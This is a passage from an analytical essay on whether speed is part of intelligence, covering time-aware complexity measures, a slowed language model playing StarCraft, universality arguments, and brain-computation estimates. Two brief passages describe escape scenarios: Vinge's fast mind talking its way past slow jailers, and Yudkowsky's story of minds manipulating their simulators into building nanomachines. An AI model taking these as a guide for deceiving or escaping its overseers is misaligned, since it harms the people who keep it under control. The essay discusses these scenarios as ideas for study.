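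Dennett's argument therefore supports part of the case it seemed to oppose. The slow species is fully intelligent by his own test when it lives on a planet where everything else is equally slow. The disagreement is only about a member of that species who comes to Earth. Dennett would say that the visitor has become less intelligent, at least in practice. It seems more natural to say that the visitor is as intelligent as before but in surroundings that are too fast for it, just as a chess master doesn't become stupid in a game with one second per move. However, some abilities do depend on surroundings, as when a fish on a beach loses the ability to breathe although its gills haven't changed.

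### Measures that count time

Several researchers have put time into a formal measure, and the details affect how much a slow thinker would lose. The computer scientist Leonid Levin did so for the complexity of a string of symbols. The usual measure is the length of the shortest program that prints the string, however long the program takes. In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984), Levin describes a measure called Kt, which adds the logarithm of the running time:

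Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p + log t) over all programs p that print x,

where t is the number of steps that p takes. Levin used natural logarithms. It is easier to work in bits, with logarithms to base 2, as *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) does.

A program can print any string of a million binary digits by storing it outright and copying it out. The program is about 1,000,000 bits long and takes about a million steps, which add 20 because 2²⁰ is roughly a million, so the total is about 1,000,020. If the string is 01 repeated half a million times, a short loop can print it. If that loop takes 100 bits to write and also runs for a million steps, its total is 120, so the string's Kt is at most 120.

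If the loop runs a hundred times slower, the total rises from 120 to about 127, because the logarithm of 100 is about 6.6. A millionfold slowdown, like the one between Dennett's twins, brings it to 140. Even then, the loop is vastly better than the program that stores everything. Kt does include time, but a fixed slowdown raises it very little.

The logarithm is there because of how search works. Somebody looking for a program that solves a problem, with no idea what it looks like, has to try candidates. One more bit of length doubles the number of candidates, and this costs the searcher as much as doubling the running time of each. Length and the logarithm of time are therefore in the same currency, and a result with a Kt of n takes roughly 2ⁿ steps to find. Levin points out that trying candidates in order of Kt, instead of in order of length, solves any search problem as fast as any method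 can, up to a constant factor. (That factor can be enormous, because it doubles with every bit of the best program.)

Kt applies to strings, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed a test for minds that takes time into account. Giving every subject the same number of minutes would be the simplest approach, but a fast agent's score would then partly reflect how many actions it had taken. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) points out that an agent with more physical time can collect more observations, for instance by moving at random very quickly at the start, and then use what it has learned for the rest of the test. A fast agent gets the same advantage from a fixed number of minutes.

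Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test instead adapts to the subject. According to *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013), the pace of the exercises changes with the subject's performance, and the result depends on how complex and how fast an environment the subject can handle. The test is "anytime", like the algorithms that Hutter discussed, because an examiner can stop it at any moment and the estimate improves the longer it runs. A slow thinker could show that it copes with very complex environments at a gentle pace, which it could never do in an ordinary timed examination. It would still score lower than a fast thinker who copes with the same environments, because speed and complexity both add to the score.

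The test's designers have to choose how much weight to give speed relative to complexity, with no obvious fact to guide them. The test also has practical problems. The 2013 paper concludes from trials of a prototype that it "does not measure intelligence properly", but still holds that the test could be universal, in the sense of giving people, animals and machines the same task through different interfaces.

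A perfectly rational agent would always choose the best action, but no real machine can do all the necessary computing in time. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian therefore asked for the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment, and they called an agent with such a program bounded optimal. Suppose that a robot has one second to decide whether to go through a closing door. On a slow computer, the bounded-optimal program may be a rule of thumb, such as stopping whenever the door moves, while on a fast one it may calculate where the door will be.

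Deadlines matter in this definition, because a program that decides too late does badly. A slow machine can still be bounded optimal if it makes the best possible use of the little computation it can do. The paper also defines a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program has it if speeding up its machine by some fixed factor would let it do as well as any rival on all sufficiently hard problems. A hundredfold slowdown therefore doesn't affect whether a program has this property, since a machine a hundred times faster would make up for it.

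Russell and Subramanian suggested that AI could usefully be defined as the study of bounded optimality, but added that this claim "may, or may not, stand the test of time." Bounded optimality would be an odd definition of intelligence, because a thermostat with the best program its tiny processor can run would be bounded optimal, and hardly anybody would call it intelligent. Bounded optimality describes how well a program uses a machine, so we would still need another measure to compare the robot with the thermostat.

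### Constant slowdowns and exponential growth

Levin's measure and asymptotic bounded optimality both treat a fixed slowdown as minor, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains why in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Aaronson grants that the difference between a computation taking 10 seconds and 20 may seem a matter for engineers, not philosophers, but this would be harder to say of the difference between 10 seconds and 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ seconds. He compares the larger gap to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

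Growth is polynomial if the number of steps rises no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n. For example, multiplying two n-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes about n² steps. Growth is exponential if adding one to n multiplies the number of steps by a fixed factor. Looking for a proof n binary symbols long by checking every possible string takes 2ⁿ steps, which doubles with each extra symbol.

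Suppose a slow thinker performs 100 steps per second and can solve a problem of size n in n² steps, while a fast machine performs a billion steps per second but needs 2ⁿ steps. When n is 100, the slow thinker needs 10,000 steps and finishes in 100 seconds. The fast machine needs about 10³⁰ steps, which would take it about 40 trillion years, or 400 billion years if it were a hundred times faster.

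When there is a deadline, the effect of a hundredfold slowdown depends on how the work grows with the size of the problem, n. If the work grows in proportion to n, the largest problem a mind can finish in time shrinks to a hundredth of its former size. If the work grows as n², it shrinks to a tenth. If the work grows as 2ⁿ, the limit falls by only six or seven, so a mind that could manage a problem of size 40 can still manage one of size 33. Raw speed therefore makes the least difference to what a mind can solve when the work grows fastest with n, and on those problems a better method helps much more than a faster brain.

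Dennett's other proposal about speed is easier to defend for this reason. In 1978 he urged Ned Block to add the condition that sensible replies count as intelligence only if the system avoids an exponential explosion of search. Block reports that Dennett held this view himself. Block also quotes Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, who thought the task of intelligence was to avert this explosion. No plausible increase in speed will keep up with an exponential explosion for long.

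Block replied that "avert" could mean postponing the explosion for long enough or avoiding it altogether, and that either meaning raises a problem. If postponing is enough, some version of the lookup machine may count as intelligent. Its builders could get it through a test of reasonable length by restricting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, or by combining a smaller store of replies with conversational tricks. If the explosion must be avoided altogether, people may not count as intelligent, since we too may only be postponing it.

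The first half of the dilemma is weaker than the second. A store small enough to fit on Earth would have to omit nearly all of the conversations in Block's original machine. To keep every reply sensible with so much less memory, the machine would have to use tricks that exploit what the conversations have in common. That begins to look like the richer kind of processing Block says his machine lacks.

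People who defend thinking machines against Searle's Chinese Room have made much the same point. As Aaronson tells it, they agree that a giant lookup table wouldn't understand anything, but say that a compact and efficient program could, because we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason to explain how it could be so compact. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting because it would mean that the difference between polynomial and exponential growth helps determine what has a mind. But he is "reluctant to take a position on such a weighty matter".

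Block also complained that the amendment was ad hoc and would not exclude every unintelligent machine. He imagined a computer that predicts a person's behaviour by calculating the path of every particle in their body. Predicting another hour of behaviour only means solving the same equations for another hour, so there is no exponential explosion. Block thought it arguable that when the person did philosophy, the machine would only be calculating particle paths. Many people would disagree, because the calculation includes everything that the person's brain does. But if Block is right, avoiding exponential search is not enough for intelligence, even if it is necessary.

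Constant factors can still matter in practice. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, points out that complexity theory leaves them out to get general results. Two systems can face the same exponential growth and still differ greatly in what they achieve, because one has faster hardware or better-written code. Aaronson concedes that a method needing 1.00000001ⁿ steps, which is exponential, would be much faster in practice than a polynomial one needing n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Dennett's twins differ only by a constant factor in speed, but only the faster one can duck in time. Complexity theory gives a good reason to think that a constant slowdown is a different kind of defect from a bad method, but not a reason to ignore deadlines.

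### Quick people and hard questions

In people, speed and intelligence are correlated. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the shared factor general intelligence, or *g*. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 172 studies and 53,542 people, which found that people with higher general intelligence have shorter reaction times on many measures.

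In their own data on 1,176 young adults from the Human Connectome Project, a large brain-imaging study, *g* had a correlation of 0.25 with a simple test of processing speed and 0.43 with a timed card-sorting test. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two scores rose together in a perfect straight line, and 0 that they had no linear relationship.) Squaring these figures shows that a linear relationship with *g* accounts for about 6% of the variation in processing-speed scores and 18% in card-sorting scores, so many slow people could still have high *g* scores.

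Speed tests use questions so easy that almost anyone would get them all right with enough time, so they measure only how long people take. Reasoning tests can include problems that some people would never solve. The participants took one of these, the Penn Matrix Reasoning Test, in which they had to work out the hidden rules behind 24 increasingly difficult patterns, with no time limit. Their scores correlated with the two speed tests at 0.16 and 0.23, more weakly than *g* did.

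Schirner and colleagues then looked at how long people took over the matrix problems they got right. High scorers took longer, and the correlation between the number of correct answers and the typical time per correct answer was 0.72. This might have been because the test stops after five wrong answers in a row, so high scorers see more of the hard problems, which take everybody longer. The researchers therefore compared people on each problem separately, and found that higher scorers were faster on the first eight problems but slower on the other sixteen.

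The paper's explanation is that people do better on hard problems when they hold partial results in mind until they have enough evidence, rather than jumping to a conclusion. In computer models fitted to the brains of 650 participants, more synchronised activity made simulated decisions slower and more often correct. Guessing may be a simpler explanation for part of the result. Guesses are quick, lucky ones count as correct answers, and low scorers probably guess more on hard problems. If so, some of the difference is between people who kept working and people who gave up.

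Either way, the high scorers were probably slower on hard problems because they took more steps, not because they took longer over each step, as a slow thinker would. They were as quick as anyone on easy problems, and quicker on average. The result counts against using the time someone takes over a hard problem as a measure of their intelligence, but it doesn't show that fast brains are no help. If two people spend five minutes on the same puzzle, the one whose brain works faster may get through more thinking in that time.

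We can't tell from the correlations, however strong, whether speed is part of intelligence. Human brains have much the same design, and nerve cells in good condition may make a person both quick to react and good at reasoning. Schirner and colleagues mention that training people to process information faster doesn't improve their performance on tests they haven't practised, which is evidence against speed causing the rest of intelligence. They also mention that reaction time predicts death better than any known risk factor except smoking, so it can predict something without being part of it.

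Some of the correlation may also come from how psychologists measure intelligence. If the tests behind a *g* score include timed ones, quick people will score higher partly because the test designers chose to reward quickness. To settle the definition by experiment, we would need two minds that differ only in speed. No two people are like that, but we can easily run the same computer program at two speeds.

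### A language model with added delay

Leong ran a small experiment of this kind and described it in *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model that was already old at the time, played StarCraft II, a war game in which players gather resources, build bases and attack each other in real time. A text interface summarised the state of the game for the model, which replied with an assessment and a list of actions. The interface then carried out the actions in order.

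The model took about 6.2 seconds on average to reply. Leong added further delays in multiples of that time and left the model itself unchanged. The opponent was the game's weakest built-in player, a simple program that follows fixed rules. Leong ran ten games at each setting:

| Added delay per reply | Games won out of 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 6.2 seconds | 10 |
| 12.3 seconds | 9 |
| 18.5 seconds | 7 |
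| 24.6 seconds | 2 |
| 30.8 seconds | 0 |

The model won almost as often when its total reply time tripled, but its win rate collapsed between a fourfold and a sixfold increase. This looks more like a threshold than a steady decline, as we would expect if the game sets deadlines. With only ten games per setting, luck could easily explain the difference between nine wins and seven, but not the difference between ten and none.

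Leong also reports a comparison with no artificial delay. The interface's developers had paused the game while the model was thinking, and the model won 11 of 20 games against a much stronger built-in opponent, at Level 5. When Leong tried to repeat this with the game running continuously, the model won none. A game that pauses for its player is like the environments in Legg and Hutter's formula, where the next event comes only after the agent has acted.

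Leong judged that the delayed model kept making good decisions and lost because it could not respond to changes in time, which may be too generous. In one loss, the model had 12,120 unspent minerals after nearly fourteen minutes, and its army consisted entirely of workers. Delay could have caused this, since the model gave orders so rarely, but it is hard to tell from the post how well it was thinking.

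Dennett could cite the table in support of his argument, since the same program won or lost depending on its speed relative to its surroundings. A defender of the slow thinker could accept every number in the table and say that the model was equally intelligent throughout. Both would expect the model to start losing at some delay, so the experiment can't decide between them. It does show that a short delay can be enough. With a delay of half a minute, a model that could compete at Level 5 with the game paused lost every time to an opponent whose only real advantage was speed.

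A commenter on the post raised a more serious problem: the model had never learned to play slowly. A good slow player would concentrate on its economy and on defences that fire automatically, while a fast one would steer individual soldiers. The commenter therefore called the drop in performance "partially illusory" and suggested training simple agents from scratch at many different speeds, on something like a continuous version of Pong. Leong hoped that newer models, which reason at length before answering, might notice that they were too slow and change their strategy without extra training.

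The same problem affects Dennett's example of a slow mind brought into our world. Such a mind would do terribly on its first day, when it would still be trying to dodge danger by reacting to it. Given a few years, it might learn to live behind a wall, set up automatic defences and choose work with distant deadlines. It would never play tennis, but the harm from its slowness would depend partly on how well it planned, and both sides would call good planning intelligent.

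## The view that general minds differ only in speed and memory

Dennett's twin machines run the same program, so they differ only in speed. A human and an alien would presumably think in quite different ways. Some people argue that this matters less than it seems, because any mind that is general enough can work out anything another can, given enough time and somewhere to write things down. If they are right, general minds differ mainly in speed and memory.

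### From general-purpose computers to general-purpose minds

The argument starts from Turing completeness. A machine is Turing complete if, given enough time and memory, people can program it to do any calculation that any other computer can do. It needs only a few basic operations, because it can emulate the other computer. It keeps a record of the other computer's memory, looks up the next instruction, works out its effect, updates the record and repeats. One step of the other computer may take hundreds of its own, but the result is the same.

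The science-fiction writer Greg Egan said in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009) that his Amiga 500, a home computer from 1988, could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. An Amiga disk held 880 kilobytes, so a program that needed a gigabyte of memory would take more than a thousand disks. Egan suspected that "something broadly similar" was true of minds, and that other beings might think faster or have more facts to hand but would use the same general-purpose tools as we do. If we met billion-year-old aliens, he believed, we could come to understand whatever they told us, "given enough patience, and a very large notebook".

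The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, makes a stronger claim in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that if our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can supply both, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If they lack something that more speed and memory could never replace, part of the world is inexplicable to us, and Deutsch thinks that believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural.

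In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch argues that if aliens had a special piece of brain for concepts we can't grasp, we could add an artificial version to our own brains. Any such piece must communicate with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed the same signals would do the same job. As for software, Deutsch holds that people are "universal explainers", able to explain anything that can be explained. He guesses that this ability arrives in a single jump rather than gradually, and that any true AI would have it too.

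Deutsch accepts that some people perform better than others. Patel mentioned a survey in which over a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether these people could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, unless they had brain damage. He attributed the difference to culture, knowledge and what people want to learn, much as someone may like the idea of speaking Mandarin but never want it enough to do the work.

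Patel objected that identical twins adopted by different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured feature of the twins might lead both sets of parents to treat them alike. This is possible, but nobody has identified the feature, and similar brains seem a simpler explanation. But even if brains explain the scores completely, that doesn't show that some ideas are permanently out of a low scorer's reach, because the twin studies measure how well people do in the time they have.

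Foresight Institute's *Intelligence and the Chinese Room* argues that if an AI is an ordinary computer program, a person could work through it with pencil and paper, like the person in Searle's room. It concludes that, in one sense, anyone intelligent enough to follow the instructions has reached a level "equivalent in power to any other possible one".

The same essay also describes a way for minds of equal speed to differ. It takes a measure of intelligence that includes speed and divides it by operations per second, which gives the amount of intelligence a program gets out of each operation. The essay argues that this must have an upper limit. Otherwise, rewriting the program could make the Chinese Room answer in real time, with one person still shuffling the cards. But programs can differ a great deal below the limit. A commenter on the *Interview with Greg Egan* mentions two chess programs,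 Chessmaster and Rybka, which run on the same hardware although Rybka is about 400 points stronger on the Elo scale that chess players use. The standard formula for Elo ratings gives the stronger side an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−400/400)) = 10/11,

or about 91% of the available points.

Someone who holds the universality view can reply that Chessmaster would play just as well if it had enough extra time for each move. On this view, some methods are better than others, but a worse method is one that takes longer. The question is then whether extra time can always make up for a worse method.

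### Vinge's dog

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), thought that speed alone could not make up for every difference between minds. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. At a million times its usual speed, the mind would live through those thousand years in less than nine hours, but it is hard to believe that it would gain any human insight.

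Vinge used the dog to separate two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" is something more than that. He thought even the weak kind would be powerful in practice. If your jailers thought a million times more slowly than you, you would have about a year to plan in every half-minute of theirs, and he had little doubt that you would eventually talk your way out.

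Deutsch told Patel that a dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself until it gets free, because it has no concept of making matters worse for a moment in order to get out. More speed wouldn't help the dog, because it would only shake faster.

Deutsch can accept everything Vinge says about the dog, because Deutsch's own claim covers only universal explainers and a dog is not one. He thinks an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody made intricate enough changes to its neurons, and Vinge allowed that we "might see something different" if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired before being sped up. They agree that speed is not enough for a mind below some threshold. Deutsch thinks humans have crossed the only threshold that matters, while Vinge thinks there may be minds as far beyond ours as ours are beyond a dog's.

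Vinge could say very little about what such minds would be like. The writer Kevin Kelly reports in The Technium's *What Will Big Brains Do?* that when he asks even AI experts to describe a mind smarter than a human's, they tend to say that it would think faster and then have nothing to add. There may be no other difference, but their failure to describe one doesn't show that, since a dog couldn't describe what its own mind lacks either.

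### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways in which a mind could greatly outperform ours.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a human brain, running at 10,000 times normal speed. In the passage that Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes, the emulation writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon and watches a friend's dropped teacup fall for several hours. (A fall of one metre takes about 0.45 seconds, so an hour and a quarter would be nearer the mark.)

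A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation across many fields. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. In *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, one commenter doubted that extra geniuses would help much. By the commenter's count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of at least a thousand between 1800 and 2000, which the commenter attributed to scientists being unable to keep up with one another's work. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries.

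A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter. Bostrom says its intelligence would exceed ours by at least as much as ours exceeds that of elephants, dolphins and chimpanzees. He thinks the brains of elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than ours, yet these animals have no complex language and can make only very limited plans. If he is right about their brains, computing power can't be what sets us apart from them. Deutsch would agree, and would say the difference is a single program that we have and they lack.

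Bostrom also distinguishes what a mind can do directly from what it can do by first building something else. He claims that each form of superintelligence could in time create the other two, so all three have the same "indirect reach". Wilks (2019) calls this conclusion odd. It is less odd if the fast mind is human, since a person with a million years to work on engineering might well design a better mind, whereas a fast dog would never create anything.

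Bostrom thinks that humans today have the same indirect reach, provided we can eventually build some form of superintelligence. This brings him quite close to Deutsch, but they differ over how to regard the machine when only it can solve a problem. Deutsch counts it as an extension of our own thinking, like a better pencil, while Bostrom counts it as another mind. Bostrom expects some of its solutions to be, for all practical purposes, beyond the direct reach of minds that are merely fast or numerous.

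### A fast civilisation studies a slow one

In *That Alien Message*, a story by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, an Earth with an average IQ of 140 sees stars brighten and dim at a rate of one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits that seem to form a picture. The next picture comes ten years later. Scientists use the first few pictures to work out what kind of space the pictured objects occupy and how they move. Over a very long time, they conclude that their universe is a simulation and that the senders live outside it. They learn the senders' psychology, get access to their network and trick someone into mixing chemicals that assemble themselves into tiny machines. The last part takes three days for the senders and half a billion years on Earth, so the humans live about 60 billion times faster than the senders.

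Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of his observations. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame. The frames could not show whether general relativity or Newton's theory was right, because the two predict almost exactly the same fall, but Yudkowsky does not claim that they could.

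The humans in *That Alien Message* have other advantages besides speed. The senders are dim as well as slow ("Their Einsteins may be our undergrads"), and the humans have a whole civilisation working on the problem, with a hundred million more people born along the way. Because the humans have all three of Bostrom's advantages, it is hard to tell how much of their success is due to speed. Still, no single human in the story is a superhuman genius, and Yudkowsky says that our own civilisation would also think of general relativity if it had ten years to study each frame. The story is a good illustration of Egan's point about what patience and a large notebook can do, but it is fiction, so the author decides whether the theories turn out to be right.

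In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly rejects this picture of progress as "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking, because the necessary experiments haven't been done. Thinking faster can't shorten an experiment that depends on how fast cells grow. To Bostrom's emulation, a one-day experiment would seem to last 27 years. Yudkowsky's humans mostly avoid this problem because the pictures contain enough information for their purposes, and they later read the senders' physics papers, which report experiments that others have already done.

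### The person with the pencil

Emulation by hand is possible "in principle", but it would take an absurdly long time. Foresight Institute puts the slowdown at "probably a quadrillion-to-one", or 10¹⁵. This fits Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second for a brain, if the person with the pencil does one operation per second. One second of the program's thought would then take

10¹⁵ seconds ÷ 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds per year ≈ 32 million years.

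At one operation per second, an hour's conversation would take 114 billion years, more than eight times the age of the universe. Someone who worked from birth to the age of eighty without sleeping would complete about 2.5 millionths of a second of thought, much less time than a nerve impulse lasts. If they wrote each result on a new line, fifty lines to a sheet, the paper for one second of thought would make a stack five times as high as the distance to the Moon. Even that rate is generous, since few people can multiply two long decimals in a second.

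As Kelly says in The Technium, all thinking is equivalent only "if you ignore time". The slow species from the earlier argument took a hundred times as long as we do, and we could still imagine meeting one of its members. With a slowdown of 10¹⁵, the person and the program could never have a conversation.

Even an immortal person with unlimited paper might not understand what the program understands. In the discussion of *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, one commenter says that a person with infinite time and a notebook could compute a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast, without being able to say anything about what the result means. Another says that in kindergarten they could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic but would have had no idea why anybody would want to, and concludes that the understanding must belong to the person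 and pencil together.

Defenders of thinking machines often answer the Chinese Room argument by saying that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the person inside doesn't. This is a good reply to Searle, but it weakens the universality argument, because it attributes the understanding to the system and not to the person. Emulating a cleverer mind by hand would show only that a human can host one, and a large enough pile of Egan's floppy disks could do that too.

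Pencil and paper can help people in a more ordinary way. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." The second commenter points out that Einstein read the important results back and kept reasoning with them, so they ended up in his head. The person emulating a superior program would have no reason to do this, and wouldn't know which of the quadrillions of numbers were important.

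Deutsch's defenders can say that he never equated computing with understanding. One of them, alanf on the forum LessWrong, points out that Deutsch allows for levels of universality between an AI and a universal explainer, which would make no sense if every general-purpose computer already understood everything. This seems a fair reading of Deutsch, but it means that he can't rely on Turing completeness to show that people can understand everything, and needs a separate argument about explanation.

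### Running a program and finding one

A Turing-complete machine can run any program it is given, if it has enough time and memory, but Turing completeness doesn't help it find the program. A commenter on the *Interview with Greg Egan* notes that earthworms also have neurons and sensors, so the same reasoning would seem to imply that earthworms could in theory understand us.

A mind could search for good ideas by checking every possible one, but the work grows exponentially with the idea's length, as it does when someone looks for a proof by checking every string. Even for an idea only twenty letters long, at five bits per letter, trying one string per second would take 4 × 10²² years. People find ideas faster by guessing well about where to look, and two minds with the same speed and memory can differ enormously in how well they guess.

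On Deutsch's view, good guessing depends on knowledge, and people can acquire knowledge. They can often learn the ideas of other humans, as when physics students learn in a term what took Einstein years to find. Because learning an idea is easier than discovering it, Egan's claim is easier to believe than Deutsch's. Egan imagines aliens who have already made their discoveries and are willing to explain them, while Deutsch's claim requires that we can make the discoveries ourselves.

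*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) accuses Deutsch of confusing this theoretical ability with actual performance, as if all Turing-complete computers were equally capable. This is partly unfair, because he says explicitly that speed and memory set limits, and gives the example of travelling-salesman problems (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) that we couldn't solve in the age of the universe. But people who ask which of two minds is more intelligent usually want to know which will find the answer this year, so it doesn't help them much to hear that both would find it eventually.

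### Is any problem closed to a patient human?

The best candidate for a permanent human limit is probably working memory, the amount we can keep in mind at once. Bostrom puts it at four or five items. Another commenter on the *Interview with Greg Egan* argues that understanding a complex relationship requires modelling several things at once, and a notebook doesn't directly help with that. It can store any number of facts, but we still have to read them back a few at a time. "Memory" in the universality argument therefore covers both storage and working memory, and unlimited notes extend only storage.

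Mathematicians prove a long theorem in pieces, name each piece, and then treat it as one item, so a person can understand a proof with thousands of steps while keeping only a few in mind at a time. Egan and Deutsch have to assume that every explanation can be broken into pieces small enough for us. Bostrom suspects that some can't, and describes problems with many interdependent parts and no steps that anyone could check separately. He wonders whether philosophers have made so little progress on their oldest questions because human brains are badly suited to them. He admits that we can't clearly see what all these problems are.

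Deutsch thinks suspicions of this kind are worth little without an explanation of why the limit exists. He told Patel that most mathematical propositions are undecidable, meaning no proof can settle them, and that we accept this because there is an argument for it. There is no comparable argument that people can't understand some law of physics. But we could still have limits that no one has proved. One commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* observes that we couldn't name something humans can't think of, so we should expect to have no examples whether or not such things exist.

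Better evidence might come from a machine whose theory kept making correct predictions even though people had tried for generations to understand the theory and failed. Deutsch could still ask for another century, or for extra hardware, since he allows people to add to their brains whatever another mind's brain has. Allowing that concedes much more than allowing a notebook. Replacing enough parts of the brain would probably let a human understand anything, but it would probably let Vinge's dog do so too.

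## How brain-equivalence figures are calculated and what they assume

The person with the pencil needs 32 million years for one second of thought only if a brain's work takes about 10¹⁵ operations per second. That number is a brain-equivalence estimate, an estimate of the FLOP/s that would be enough to do what a human brain does. Nobody has measured it, and other estimates differ widely. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey of published estimates by AI Impacts, gives a range from 10¹² to 10²⁸. A single V100 chip is a hundred times faster than it needs to be if the lowest figure is right, but LineShine would take about 144 years to do one second of a brain's work if the highest is.

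### Counting signals at synapses

The commonest method is to count the brain's signals. When a neuron's voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along its output fibre. The fibre ends at contact points with other neurons, called synapses. A spike that arrives at a synapse usually releases chemicals that push the next neuron's voltage up or down, and the typical size of the push is the synapse's weight. The simplest way to model this on a computer is to add the weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. The whole brain then needs

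FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike.

With 10¹⁴ synapses, one spike per second and one FLOP per spike, the result is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

All three inputs are uncertain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the full study behind the summary quoted earlier, Carlsmith estimates that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, based on the 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron that most sources report.

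Many older estimates assume that neurons average about 100 spikes per second. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the brain doesn't have enough energy to sustain that average. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in every neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and that 13 would use more than the whole body. Recordings may also exaggerate the average, since electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith therefore uses an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second.

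One FLOP per spike may be too few. A spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds as channels in the receiving cell open and close. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for this alone. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike, and Ray Kurzweil once allowed 1,000.

| Case | Synapses | Spikes per second | FLOP per spike | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10¹⁴ | 1 | 1 | 10¹⁴ |
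| Slower firing | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |
| More synapses | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 | 10¹⁵ |
| Older firing rate | 10¹⁴ | 100 | 1 | 10¹⁶ |
| More work per spike | 10¹⁴ | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil's allowance per spike | 10¹⁴ | 1 | 1,000 | 10¹⁷ |
| Every input at its highest | 10¹⁵ | 100 | 1,000 | 10²⁰ |

The inputs in the table are all serious proposals, but the results range from 10¹³ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's narrower input ranges give results from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, which still differ by a factor of ten thousand.

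Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ comes from the same formula. In 2005 he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each to get 10¹⁴ connections. He assumed that each connection needs five milliseconds to reset, which allows 200 signals per second and gives 2 × 10¹⁶, or roughly 10¹⁶. But 200 per second is the maximum such a connection could carry, not the average. At one spike per second, his 10¹⁴ connections give a figure of 10¹⁴. His separate upper estimate of 10¹⁹, for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce someone's personality, allows 1,000 calculations per signal.

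The formula also counts no operations for a synapse when no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at regular intervals, even when no spike arrives. With an update every millisecond and one FLOP per update, simulating 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The increase comes entirely from how the simulation is programmed.

### Working out when a neuron fires

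A full model also has to work out when each neuron fires. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so this might seem a minor cost. But a program may have to check each neuron hundreds or thousands of times a second, and the models that neuroscientists use for this differ enormously in detail. Carlsmith compares several:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
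|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold rule, applied every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's two-equation model | 13,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks currents through the cell's membrane | 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Beniaguev and colleagues' neural network | 20 billion | 2 × 10²¹ |

The last row comes from a 2020 experiment. David Beniaguev and colleagues took a very detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output from its input. This took a network with seven layers, but a single hidden layer was enough when they removed the effects of one type of receptor, called NMDA. This suggests that a real neuron may do much more than add up its inputs.

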